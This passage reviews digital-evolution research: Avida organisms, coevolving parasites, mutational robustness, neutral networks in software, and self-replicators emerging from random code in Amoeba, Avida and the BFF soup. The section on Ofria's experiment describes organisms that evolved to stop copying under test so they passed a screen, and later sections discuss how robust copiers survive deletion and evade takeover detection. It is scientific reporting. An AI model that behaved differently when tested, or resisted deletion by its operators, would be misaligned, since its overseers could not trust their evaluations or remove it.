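A complete set of knockouts would show which instructions are necessary for EQU, but not whether each one computes part of the answer, moves a number to the right register or merely keeps other instructions in position. The traced lineage records when each instruction arrived and what the organism gained or lost at the time, but an instruction that arrived as part of one function may do a different job in another. One lineage also doesn't explain the others, because the solutions varied between populations and EQU first appeared anywhere from 51 to 721 steps from the ancestor.

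Adami had the same trouble with simpler arithmetic. He told Discover (2005) that in the late 1990s he had evolved organisms that could add, and that some of their methods were obvious but others "seemed completely insane".

Patient analysis can reveal how a single evolved program works. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) examined organisms that earned rewards for following a trail of nutrients. Lehman and colleagues, who retell the story, explain that the organisms could sense whether they were on the trail and which way it turned, but not where it ended. The researchers therefore expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. One organism got a perfect score, and analysis showed that it had evolved a way to count its steps and stop at the right number. This fixed count implies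 that the organism would stop too early on a longer trail, even though its perfect score suggests that it could detect the end.

### Organisms that stopped copying under test

Avida lets a researcher pause a run whenever a mutation occurs, measure the mutant and decide whether to let it live. Lenski described this screening in the 2003 article *Digital Evolution* as a way to do "impossible" experiments. Covert and colleagues barred harmful mutations to see what they contributed. Ofria barred helpful ones instead.

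As Lehman and colleagues tell it, Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, under which programs that tolerate damage can displace faster but more fragile ones. His organisms were becoming more robust, but they were also getting better at the rewarded tasks and so copying themselves faster. To study robustness alone, he had the system pause at each mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population.

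Replication rates should then never have risen, but after staying level at first, they began to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, whereas the numbers in the main environment varied at random. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test numbers, so they passed the screening as harmless failures. Back in the main environment, where the numbers were different, they performed their tasks and copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

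Ofria called this "playing dead", but the organisms need not have known about the test or meant to deceive anyone. Avida's programs already read numbers and act on them, so a mutation can easily make copying depend on which number comes in. The Avida program that waited for a message before reproducing had evolved a similar condition. A program that stops copying when it reads a few specific 32-bit numbers used in the test is almost unaffected in normal life, because those numbers rarely come up. If it or a descendant then gains a mutation that speeds up copying, the screen does not detect it. The same mutation in a program without the stopping condition leads to deletion. Ofria's screen thus removed every improved program except those whose improvement did not show in the test, and these multiplied because they copied faster.

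He then gave the test environment random numbers drawn in the same way as those in the main environment, so programs had no difference to respond to. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. A program can do this by using its random inputs, for example by performing a task only when one of the numbers is odd. If it performs the task half the time, it has a 50 percent chance of looking slow during its one test.

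Rough arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose that a task multiplies an organism's speed by r, that the organism performs it with probability p, and that a fraction u of newborns carry a new mutation and so face the test. Suppose also that the system deletes any organism that performs the task while under test. Compared with a program that never performs it, the organism's line grows by a factor of roughly

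(1 − u × p) × (1 + p × (r − 1))

The first factor is the share of offspring that survive screening, and the second is their average speed. If the task doubles speed, the organism performs it half the time, and one newborn in five is a mutant, the result is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, a large advantage. If every newborn faced the test, the result would be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the strategy would fail. But with a reward as large as the one for EQU in Lenski's experiment, the result would be 0.5 × 16.5 = 8.25, and the strategy would succeed even if every newborn faced the test.

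Ofria stopped the increase by giving up the separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent while the organisms were living in the population, and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. A program could no longer survive by replicating slowly in the test and quickly in the population, because he now measured its speed in the population, where fast replication was useful to it.

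The account of Ofria's organisms is a first-hand anecdote. It gives no number of runs, no comparison group and no listing of an evolved program. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, with the people who supplied them as co-authors. They chose stories for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such behavior is.

In an earlier version of the story, published in Discover, Ofria said instead that organisms under test "stopped processing numbers", which would mean that they gave up the rewarded tasks but not necessarily copying. Either behavior would have passed a screen that deleted only faster mutants, so the discrepancy does not affect the explanation, though it leaves unclear what the programs did. The story is good evidence that selection can produce organisms that behave differently under test, because Ofria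 found the cue, changed it and saw the organisms' behavior change. It does not show how often this happens or how long it takes.

### Hosts and parasites with rules

In Ofria's experiment, the organisms evolved, but the screen changed only when he changed it. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) let both the organisms and their parasites evolve. They built the parasites and the rules of infection into the experiment, whereas Ray's parasites arose by mutation.

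Performing any of the nine logic functions gave a host the resources it needed to reproduce, and harder functions gave no more than easy ones. Each function also exposed the host to infection, because a parasite could infect any host that performed at least one of the same functions, even if their code carried it out differently. The parasite then took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each for 500,000 updates (an update is the time in which an organism executes an average of 30 instructions). Every population began with a single host that could perform only NOT. In the parasite runs, they waited 2,000 updates and then added 400 parasites that also performed only NOT. They measured a host's complexity as the smallest number of NANDs needed for the hardest function it performed.

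EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. This is consistent with Lenski's finding that EQU needs useful simpler functions, because every simpler function still benefited its host here. Parasites selected for hosts that abandoned those functions for harder ones. Complexity also rose slightly without parasites, which Zaman and colleagues attribute to the starting point. A host that performed no function could not reproduce, so a population that began with NOT could only drift towards greater complexity.

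The rules don't support the obvious explanation for the parasites' effect, which is an arms race. A host that performs EQU is no better protected than one that performs NOT if its parasites can perform EQU. Hosts could have escaped by switching from NOT to NAND, which is equally simple, and then switched back once the parasites had followed. In fact, the first new function to evolve was usually NAND.

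Zaman and colleagues argue that the parasites' accumulated abilities prevented this cycling. Most hosts performed a single function, while parasites often performed four or five and could still infect types of host that had become rare. Returning to an old function therefore did not protect a host. It had to find a function that few parasites could perform, and once the easy ones were used up, only hard ones remained. The researchers call this retained range of targets the parasite population's "memory", though it depends on which parasites are present and is not stored in any individual parasite.

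The researchers tested the idea without a population, in a "challenge" experiment. They picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Each parasite needed to infect only the latest host, so it gained nothing by keeping the ability to infect earlier ones. The hosts did not end up statistically significantly more complex than hosts that had never been exposed to parasites.

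Other experiments kept a varied population of parasites but stopped it from responding to the hosts:

| Parasites | Complexity of hosts at the end |
|---|---|
| None | Lowest |
| One at a time, in the challenge experiment | About the same as with none |
| Removed halfway through | Higher than with none, lower than with coevolution |
| Frozen as they were halfway through an earlier run | Higher than with none, lower than with coevolution |
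| Changing over time, but replayed from an earlier run | Higher than with none, lower than with coevolution |
| Coevolving with the hosts | Highest |

The replayed parasites changed as much as the originals had, but no longer in response to the hosts. Hosts drove them to extinction in 30 runs, compared with 12 when both could evolve. This is strong evidence that the feedback between hosts and parasites mattered, not just the parasites' variety or continual change. In the experiment that removed parasites halfway through, the hosts lost much of their complexity over the next 250,000 updates but remained more complex than hosts that had never been exposed to parasites.

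Zaman and colleagues also started populations with hosts and parasites that could already perform EQU. Complexity fell at first, because hosts escaped parasites by evolving easier functions that the parasites could not yet perform. Once these functions were used up, complexity leveled off at about the same level as in the original runs. This makes it unlikely that the original result depended on starting with NOT.

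Limited resources can have the same effect as parasites. Ofria told Discover that he had repeated the original EQU experiment with a limited supply of numbers, divided so that each portion could be used for only one kind of task. The more organisms drew on a portion, the less each gained. EQU evolved in every trial and took a fifth of the time. He suspected this was because there were several kinds of organism instead of one. The figures come from a magazine interview, but the result fits with Zaman's, since in both cases a function becomes less valuable as more organisms use it.

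The parasites also changed how the hosts' code responded to mutation. The researchers took the most common host from each population at the end of the run, tried every possible change to a single instruction, and looked for changes that swapped one function for another without an intermediate stage in which the host performed both or neither. Such changes were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller in absolute terms, but remained, when they compared pairs of hosts that performed exactly the same functions.

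A host that performs two functions is exposed to the parasites of both, and a host that performs none starves, so the safest way to escape is to swap one function directly for another. Lineages whose code happened to allow this swap with a single mutation were more likely to survive. Two hosts could therefore perform the same function equally well but differ greatly in how easily their descendants would stop performing it, and no test of their present behavior would reveal the difference.

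## Programs that last because they tolerate damage

Differences in how code responds to mutation, like those among Zaman's hosts, also affect which lineages last. A mutation is neutral if it leaves a program's measured performance intact, and a program's mutational robustness is the share of its possible mutations that are neutral. If two programs copy themselves at the same speed, the more robust one leaves more working descendants because copying errors break fewer of its offspring. If errors are frequent enough, a more robust program can displace one that copies itself faster.

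### When the slower copier wins

Suppose that a program makes w copies of itself per unit of time, and that each copy carries U mutations on average. A share v of all mutations is neutral and, to keep the model simple, every other mutation is fatal. A copy then carries an average of U(1 − v) fatal mutations. If mutations strike independently, the chance that it carries none is exp(−U(1 − v)), so the program produces working copies at the rate

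effective growth = w × exp(−U(1 − v))

The table compares a fast, fragile program (w = 2.0, v = 0.3) with a slow, robust one (w = 1.5, v = 0.7).

| Mutations per copy (U) | Fast, fragile | Slow, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.39 |
| 0.72 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The two growth rates are equal when U = ln(2.0 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.3), or about 0.72, and above that mutation rate the slower program grows faster. At one mutation per copy, its growth rate is higher by about 0.118, so if it starts with one copy for every 1,000 of the other program, it catches up in about 59 units of time.

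According to *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003), population geneticists missed this effect for more than 30 years. They relied on a 1966 result by Kimura and Maruyama, which put the average fitness of an asexual population at exp(−U) times that of its fastest member, regardless of other details. The result assumes that the fastest member has no neutral mutations. If v is zero for both programs in the formula above, they lose the same share of their offspring to errors, and the faster one always wins.

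Many mutations slow a program down rather than killing it or having no effect. Biologists picture this range of effects as a landscape in which each genotype is a point whose height is its copying speed. A program on a tall, narrow peak copies quickly, but most of its mutants land far down the slopes. On a low, wide peak, the mutants are nearly as fast as their parent, which is why researchers call the effect "survival of the flattest".

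An appendix to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case in which copying speed falls along a bell curve with distance from a peak, and each mutation shifts the offspring by a random amount. Suppose one peak has a height of 2.0, and another has a height of 1.5 but is three times as wide. If a typical mutation in a single trait is as large as the narrow peak's width, the population on the higher peak settles at an average speed of about 1.24 and the one on the lower peak at about 1.27, so the lower peak narrowly wins. If mutations are a third as large, the averages are 1.69 and 1.42, and the higher peak wins.

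Wilke and Adami report that a slow, robust mutant that starts as a single copy among faster rivals has a chance of taking over if, and only if, the strain it would grow into has the advantage. The mutant's own speed has little effect on that chance.

### The test in Avida

Wilke and several colleagues tested the prediction with digital organisms in Avida in 2001. They started two populations from each of 40 evolved ancestors, giving one four times the mutation rate of the other and keeping all other conditions identical. After 1,000 generations, they compared the most common organisms from the two populations in each pair. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the other.

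The researchers then made the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. At low rates, the faster one always won. At high rates, the slower one drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs, including two in which the loser was more than ten times as fast. The researchers could predict roughly where the outcome would switch by measuring how quickly each strain's average fitness fell as the mutation rate rose.

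Choosing the pairs with the largest differences in speed made the test harder for the robust organisms. The other 28 pairs were left out because their differences in speed were too small. The result of 12 out of 12 therefore describes what happens when a slow, robust organism competes with a fast, fragile one, but it doesn't measure how often high mutation rates produce slow, robust organisms.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. But they noticed that the first team had used the same random starting priorities for every competition between a given pair. When they drew new priorities each time, the slower organism began to win at a higher mutation rate in eight pairs, at about the same rate in two and at a much lower rate in one. The twelfth pair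 showed no clear pattern. The average rate at which the slower organism began to win rose from about 1.4 mutations per copy to about 2.0.

The switching points that Comas and colleagues found are high mutation rates. Lenski's populations, which evolved the EQU function, had a lower rate than any of them, at 0.225 mutations per birth. Comas and colleagues doubted that the result applied to viruses, which usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer.

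Evidence from other systems is mixed. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became rarer over time under a high mutation rate, while neutral or mildly harmful ones became more common. This shows that robustness evolved, but not that a slow type beat a fast one. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* says that researchers later extended the Avida experiments to phages, viruses that infect bacteria. But in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated replicators from flat regions lost all but one competition against those from steep regions, although the two kinds replicated at comparable rates. Parasites were much more common among the flat ones, which may have held them back.

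If the mutation rate keeps rising, it eventually reaches the error threshold, where selection fails to preserve even the best genotype. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, show in a very simple model that crossing this threshold resembles displacement by a more robust competitor, because the slower mutants outgrow the program that produced them. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* notes that a shift to more robust genotypes can delay or prevent extinction. Ray's organisms died out at high enough error rates, but someone who tried to clear a population by raising the error rate and stopped too soon could leave behind the programs that are hardest to damage.

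### What makes a program robust

Extra, useless code can absorb mutations, but Avida's organisms became more robust even when experimenters fixed their length. They usually became slower as well. Wilke and Adami say that the organisms recoded their genetic information in a more fault-tolerant form, sometimes by adding redundancy or dropping highly optimized functions. They concede that they do not understand well what makes a genome robust.

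The cause is easier to see in a simpler system. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) compares three 32-byte designs for a self-replicator, written for a simulated Z80, an early home-computer processor. One design fills all 32 bytes with a repeated pair of instructions that copies the program piece by piece. Another uses an 11-byte loop. The third needs only four bytes because the Z80 has an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Its other 28 bytes can contain anything.

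In each trial, the researchers damaged the program one, four or eight times, each time replacing a random byte and then running the program. They counted a trial as a success if the program's last copy of itself was exact. In 100 trials of each design at each level of damage, the four-byte copier succeeded most often and the 32-byte design least often.

This ranking is expected because a random change is less likely to hit a working byte in a program that has fewer of them. A random change hits one of the compact copier's four working bytes one time in eight. If every such hit is fatal, about 34 percent of these copiers should survive eight changes, compared with about 3 percent of the 11-byte loops. In the simulations, the four-byte design eventually replaced the 32-byte one even when programs had no tasks to perform. Cicala and colleagues attribute this to the four-byte design's robustness.

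### Networks of neutral variants

If two programs perform equally well and differ by one mutation, a lineage can move from one to the other without losing performance. A neutral network is a set of programs connected by such neutral mutations. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines the term slightly more loosely, requiring only that members have approximately the same fitness.

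Selection acts within such a network even though all its members copy themselves at the same speed. Suppose only three versions of a program work, A, B and C, and each has four possible mutations. One of A's mutations turns it into B, and so does one of C's. One of B's mutations turns it into A, and another turns it into C. All other mutations are fatal. A and C therefore lose three of every four mutated offspring, while B loses only two.

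The population settles in the ratio 1 : √2 : 1, with B making up about 41 percent and the others about 29 percent each, whereas chance alone would give each version a third. At that ratio, the average program has 1.41 neutral mutations available, compared with 1.33 if the three were equally common. Wilke and Adami describe the general rule, which van Nimwegen and colleagues first derived. The average number of neutral mutations equals the largest eigenvalue of a table of ones and zeros that shows which genotypes are one mutation apart (√2 in the example). A population thus moves toward the densely connected parts of its network.

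No single mutation turns A into C, but a lineage can reach C through B without ever failing. In a larger network, many such steps can rewrite much of a program's text while it keeps doing the same job.

Schulte and colleagues observed this in ordinary software. They made random edits to a sorting program of 175 assembly instructions, keeping each edited version only if it still passed all the tests, until they had 100 programs that were each 250 neutral edits away from the original. The share of edits that the programs could tolerate rose, as the theory predicts. The programs also grew longer, so the researchers repeated the experiment and rejected any version longer than the original. The share still rose, but only slightly.

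A list of known versions is of little use against this kind of drift. A program of 175 instructions has roughly 46,000 possible single edits of the kinds Schulte's team used (copying, deleting or swapping instructions). If a quarter are neutral, more than 10,000 working variants are one edit away, and each of those can be edited in turn to produce more.

### The robustness of ordinary software

Programmers don't select their programs for surviving random mutations, yet 36.8 percent of the edited programs in Schulte's study passed every test. The obvious objection is that weak tests inflate this figure, and the researchers tried to answer it by including programs with very different tests:

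| Programs | Share of statements the tests run | Edits that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
| Four benchmark programs from Siemens | 82–96% | 29.8% |
| Fourteen production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

The Siemens programs are the best evidence against the objection. Researchers had built up the programs' test suites over several studies, and three of the four programs had more than 2,000 tests each.

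But a test can run a line of code without checking its result. When the researchers tested a bubble sort only for whether it compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8 percent of the edits passed. When the tests checked the output, 27.3 percent of edits to its source code passed. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1 percent of assembly edits passed one set of tests, and 72.3 percent passed another. The second set was larger and ran more of the code. The team edited only code that the tests ran, so changing the tests also changed which code could be edited. Schulte and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend strongly on the tests, but this comparison suggests that for some programs it does.

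They also reply that a neutral edit need not reveal a gap in the tests, because a task usually has many correct solutions. A sorting program, for example, can sort either half of a list first. Of the 35 surviving bubble sorts that the team checked by hand, ten changed internal values that did not affect the result and six did extra or redundant work. These programs were still correct, so a test should not reject them.

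Another 12 of the 35 printed different spacing between the sorted numbers. The team's specification allowed any spacing, but a program that reads the output might not accept it. If those 12 counted as failures, the bubble sort's robustness would fall from about 27 percent to about 18 percent. Testing alone therefore can't determine whether a mutation is neutral, because that depends partly on what people want from the program.

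Recent papers still disagree about whether this tolerance is desirable. *Software Entropy* (2026) treats many nearby variants passing a program's tests as a sign that the tests are too permissive, which it considers generally undesirable. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) regard neutral mutations as potentially useful. Citing studies from 2013 to 2015, they report that about 30 percent of source-code mutations are harmless, and say that nobody has yet explained why software is so robust. The results for the small sorting programs justify a more modest claim than the overall average does, namely that roughly a quarter of random edits can leave even a thoroughly tested program working.

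Schulte and colleagues also planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, using tests that did not detect the bugs. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant happened to fix a planted bug. An edit can also introduce a fault that the tests miss, so a neutral network defined by tests may contain programs that behave very differently in untested conditions.

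### Random edits and deletion

None of these experiments shows that a robust program is hard to delete. Some of Schulte's edits were deletions, but each removed only a single statement or instruction. A program that tolerates many such small changes still can't run once all its instructions are erased.

A robust program's chance of surviving also falls quickly as damage accumulates. If a program tolerates 70 percent of mutations and each mutation acts independently, it has a 34 percent chance of surviving three mutations and less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving 20. The sorting programs that were 250 edits from their ancestor still worked because the researchers discarded every version that failed along the way. Making 250 random edits at once would almost certainly have broken the program.

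Deliberate damage can be far more effective than random damage. The compact Z80 copier survives most random changes because 28 of its 32 bytes do not matter, but someone who knows the four that matter can stop it by overwriting them. Robustness helps a lineage when an operator damages code at random or searches for an exact sequence that its descendants no longer contain, but it gives no protection against an operator who can find a program and knows how it works.

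Robustness can even slow a lineage's recovery. If an operator deletes 99.9 percent of a population and leaves the freed memory empty, then at 0.25 mutations per copy, the fast, fragile program from the first example would need about 4.1 units of time to return to its former numbers, and the slow, robust one would need about 5.0. The robust program recovers sooner only when copying errors are frequent enough that it would also win the competition.

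## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Almost all the digital organisms described so far descend from a program that somebody wrote to copy itself, such as Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor. Several researchers have instead filled a simulated memory with random code and waited to see whether a copier would appear. If copiers can arise this way, they can come back after someone deletes them all, as Tierra's parasites can.

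### Coreworld and Amoeba

Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues made one of the first attempts with a system that became known as Coreworld. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes an early version. Its memory was a ring of 3,584 places, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction. Up to 220 pointers moved around the ring and executed the instructions they landed on. The copy instruction sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of an exact copy, and new pointers appeared at random places.

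With random code alone, the pointers fell into simple loops or got stuck on instructions that sent them back to the same place. In one run, 212 of the 220 pointers were stuck this way after 435,000 updates of the memory. The researchers got more interesting results when they added a hand-written copier of eight instructions. It soon broke down, as all their hand-written programs did under this much noise, but it left behind damaged copying loops that made many copies of other instructions.

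In some of these runs, a mixture of two instructions, MOV and SPL, took over. MOV copies an instruction, and SPL creates an extra pointer. MOV mostly copied MOV and SPL, while SPL supplied the pointers that kept both running. After about 100,000 updates, one memory contained more than 800 copies of each. Because the mixture had no particular order, it tolerated noise well and had no fixed genotype that an operator could search for.

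In 1996, Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories produced true self-replicators from random programs. His system, Amoeba, had 1,000 slots for short programs built from 16 kinds of instruction. In each generation, it deleted about a third of the programs and put new random ones in about 50 of the empty slots. Pargellis estimated that one random program in 10,000 could copy itself. At that rate, the new random programs alone would include a self-replicator about once every 200 generations.

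The choice of instructions in Amoeba made self-copying programs common. Reserving memory and separating from the offspring took one instruction each, and the simulated processor started with useful numbers in its registers. The shortest copier needed only five instructions. Tyler (1996), in *Modelling of abiogenesis*, objected that Amoeba started with meaningful instructions and with routines that strung them together and executed them, and so assumed much of what a theory of life's origin has to explain.

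Later versions gave the programs less help. One had 32 instructions, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* reports that colonies arose whose members had only seven of the nine. This was possible because neighbors shared the pointers that executed their code. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) describe another version, in which programs could write over one another, in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*. They had expected copiers to be very unlikely there, but copiers did appear. First some instructions became more common than others, then short pieces of code spread through memory, and finally some of these pieces combined into a copier.

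### Counting the copiers in Avida

Avida's language is small enough for researchers to check every short program. It has 26 instructions, so there are 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible programs of eight instructions. C G, LaBar and colleagues tested them all in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017) and found 914 self-replicators, about one in 230 million. They found none among the 8 billion programs of seven instructions.

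All 914 copiers contain the three instructions that reserve memory, copy one instruction and split off the offspring. They form two families with different copying loops, and single mutations cannot turn a member of one family into a member of the other if every program along the way must also be a working eight-instruction copier. When each copier evolved separately in the environment that rewards logic functions, only one family evolved any of them. In 200 contests that started with all 914 copiers together, three of the fastest gave rise to the winning population 131 times. Which copier arises first therefore matters a great deal if copiers are rare, but much less if many appear at once and compete.

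Longer programs copy themselves more often. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 copiers, or one in about 17 million. They expressed this rarity as an amount of information:

information = −log₂₆(copiers ÷ programs tested)

Finding a self-copying program among random programs of 15 instructions is roughly as hard as guessing a particular sequence of about 5.1 instructions. For programs of eight instructions, the equivalent length is about 5.9. Copiers are easier to find among the longer programs because there are more places to put the few instructions needed for copying.

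Adami and LaBar then counted how often each instruction appeared in the 58 copiers and generated another billion random programs with the same frequencies. They found 14,495 copiers, 250 times as many. The instructions were still in random order, so the increase came from making the useful ones more common.

These counts include only programs whose offspring could also reproduce, since many programs divided once into two that could not divide again. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) also describes "proto-replicators", which do not copy themselves accurately but produce offspring that do.

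### The Google soup

Avida's copiers still depend on special instructions for reserving memory and dividing. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google described a system without such instructions in *Computational Life*. It began with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two programs into a 128-byte tape, ran the tape as a single program for a limited number of steps, cut it in half and returned both halves to the pool. The system did not score programs, add new ones or delete old ones, so a program disappeared only when code or a random change overwrote it.

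The programs were written in BFF, a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions and the rest did nothing, so a random program contained two or three instructions on average. The language has two heads, which mark positions on the tape. Five instructions are enough for a copying loop:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
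| `[` | Start the loop, or skip it if the byte under the first head is zero |
| `{` | Move the second head back one place |
| `.` | Copy the byte under the first head to the second head's position |
| `>` | Move the first head forward one place |
| `]` | Repeat the loop unless the byte under the first head is zero |

Both heads start at the first byte. The tape is circular, so moving the second head back takes it to byte 128. The first pass copies byte 1 to position 128, the second copies byte 2 to position 127, and so on. After 64 passes, the second program is a mirror image of the first. If the first program reads the same in both directions, the copy is exact. If it has the loop at the front and the loop's mirror image at the back, the copies still work but alternate between two forms. The loop stops early if it meets a zero byte.

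The researchers reported how often copiers took over the soup under several conditions:

| Condition | Runs that ended in takeover |
|---|---|
| Standard soup, within 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Standard soup, short runs | 3 in 1,000 |
| One hand-written copier planted at the start | 22% |
| No random changes to bytes | About half |

(An epoch is a round of pairings across the whole soup.)

The researchers concluded that most copiers arose because programs rewrote themselves and one another. If the initial random soups had often contained a copier, more of the short runs should have ended in takeover, since a single planted copier took over about a fifth of the time. Takeovers were also just as common without random changes, so those changes were not essential.

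It may seem odd that a working copier usually failed when planted. One reason is that it can destroy itself. If it is second on the tape and execution reaches its loop, the heads still start at the beginning of the first program, so the loop copies its partner over itself. A stray `]` in the partner usually prevents this by ending the run first, and about 22 percent of random partners contain one. Early on, then, the copier gains a copy in 50 percent of its encounters and destroys itself in about 39 percent. The chance that a lineage with those odds survives is

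1 − (0.39 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.22

This is very close to the reported figure, though the model is crude enough that the match may be partly luck.

Once a copier survives this stage, its copies increase by about 11 percent per epoch in a well-mixed soup, where any two programs can meet. At that rate, one copy would become 131,072 in roughly 110 epochs. Copiers also took over when the researchers arranged programs on a grid and let them interact only with nearby ones, but more slowly. Copiers in the middle of a patch have only other copiers around them, so the patch grows only at its edge, and the number of copies increases with the square of time instead of by a fixed percentage.

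Programs sometimes kept evolving after a copier had taken over. In soups of programs for the simulated Z80 processor, copiers spread in successive waves. Early ones copied themselves piece by piece, and later ones used the Z80's instruction for copying a whole block of memory. Cicala and colleagues compared hand-written copiers of both kinds and found that the block copiers survive damage better.

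### Detecting a takeover

Nobody can inspect 131,072 programs by eye after every epoch. The Google researchers therefore used a measure that they called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − (K ÷ n)

Shannon entropy per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte separately, given how common each value is. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the entire soup, and n is the number of bytes in the soup. K cannot be computed in general, so the researchers compressed the soup with ordinary software and used the compressed size instead.

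The measure is high when bytes form patterns that their individual frequencies do not explain. A random soup needs 8 bits per byte by either method, so its high-order entropy is 8 − 8 = 0. A soup filled with one repeated byte scores 0 − 0 = 0. But suppose every program is the same sequence of 64 different bytes. Encoding each byte separately takes 6 bits, while the compressed file needs to contain the sequence only once, so the score is close to 6.

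The researchers also gave each byte a tracer token that records when and where it entered the soup. When a program copies a byte, the token is copied with it. A soup of this size starts with about 8.4 million different tokens, and the number falls sharply when a copier takes over, because most bytes are then copies of a few originals. Tracing the tokens back in time leads to the bytes that formed the successful copier.

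High-order entropy shows when a copier has become common, but not when the first one appeared. A single copier takes up 64 of the soup's 8.4 million bytes, too few to noticeably change the compressed size, so one that is overwritten an epoch later goes undetected. The figures for takeover also miss copiers that don't spread. They combine the chance that a copier arises with the chance that it spreads, so anything that prevents spreading looks as if it prevents copiers from arising.

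### Testing programs one at a time

In July 2026, a team that included two of the original researchers separated the two questions. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that tests one program at a time. The detector puts the program in the first half of a tape, fills the second half with random bytes and runs the tape. It then moves the contents of the second half to the first half of a new tape and fills the rest with random bytes again. After five such runs, a real copier should have produced a fifth-generation copy that still works.

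The detector does this in several independent chains and compares the final tapes. It counts the positions in the first halves where at least three tapes match the original program, and the positions in the second halves where at least three tapes match each other. The lower count is the program's score, and a program that scores at least 48 out of 64 counts as a self-replicator. The threshold is below 64 because some self-replicators leave a few unused bytes of their partner in place. The researchers say that any threshold above about 20 would give similar results.

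The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a different position in the other half. It can also wrongly give a high score to a program that shifts by two places with each copy, even though the copying code eventually wraps around and breaks.

Knierim and colleagues used the detector to ask whether the soup was a good way of finding copiers at all. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first copier appeared:

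| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies the soup produces just before takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because this dialect of BFF reads the heads' starting positions from the tape. If the heads start 64 places apart, they point to the same place in each program, so the loop can copy bytes in order without lining up the heads first.

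The soup thus finds copiers about six times as fast as plain random sampling, but far more slowly than random sampling with well-chosen frequencies. The researchers describe the best method as about 25 times as efficient as the soup, but by their own count of programs tested it is about 53 times as efficient. The figure of 25 seems to come from counting the soup's 2.5 million interactions, each of which changes two programs. Tuned sampling found copiers about 300 times as often as plain sampling in BFF, similar to the 250 times in Avida.

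Whether this comparison is fair depends on how much knowledge went into the tuning. Making half of all bytes instructions requires knowing which bytes are instructions, and adding the value 64 requires knowing how copying works. The soup starts with all bytes equally frequent and makes the useful ones more common without that knowledge, much as Greenbaum and Pargellis observed in Amoeba. Knierim and colleagues considered whether this is the soup's real contribution, but they argue that the frequencies it reaches are not especially good, because simply making half of all bytes instructions finds copiers almost four times as fast.

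A second test changed programs gradually instead of replacing them. In each step, every byte had a small chance of changing to a random value, and the programs never interacted. In the soup, between 1 and 2 percent of bytes change per interaction before takeover. At those rates, the number of programs tested before the first copier was:

| Random changes | 1% of bytes per step | 2% of bytes per step |
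|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 440 million | 200 million |
| Frequencies from the soup | 19 million | 10 million |
| Half instructions | 4.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Half instructions, with 64 added | 990,000 | 520,000 |

These numbers are more favorable to the soup. When all values were equally likely, the random walk needed 40 to 88 times as many programs as the soup, and even with the soup's own frequencies it needed two to four times as many. It needed fewer than the soup only with hand-tuned frequencies. The researchers' conclusion that random mutation is at least as powerful as interaction for finding copiers therefore holds for tuned mutation, but not for the uniform random changes that most people would have in mind.

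### Copiers that arise but do not spread

Complex organisms descend from simpler ones, and copiers may likewise be assembled from pieces that earlier copying has already put together. Knierim and colleagues call it a merger when a program copies a run of two or more bytes that had never been copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, forming a family tree. The researchers also tested the claim that copiers would stop emerging if they limited this tree's depth (how many mergers lie behind a piece of code) or its width (how many different parents it has).

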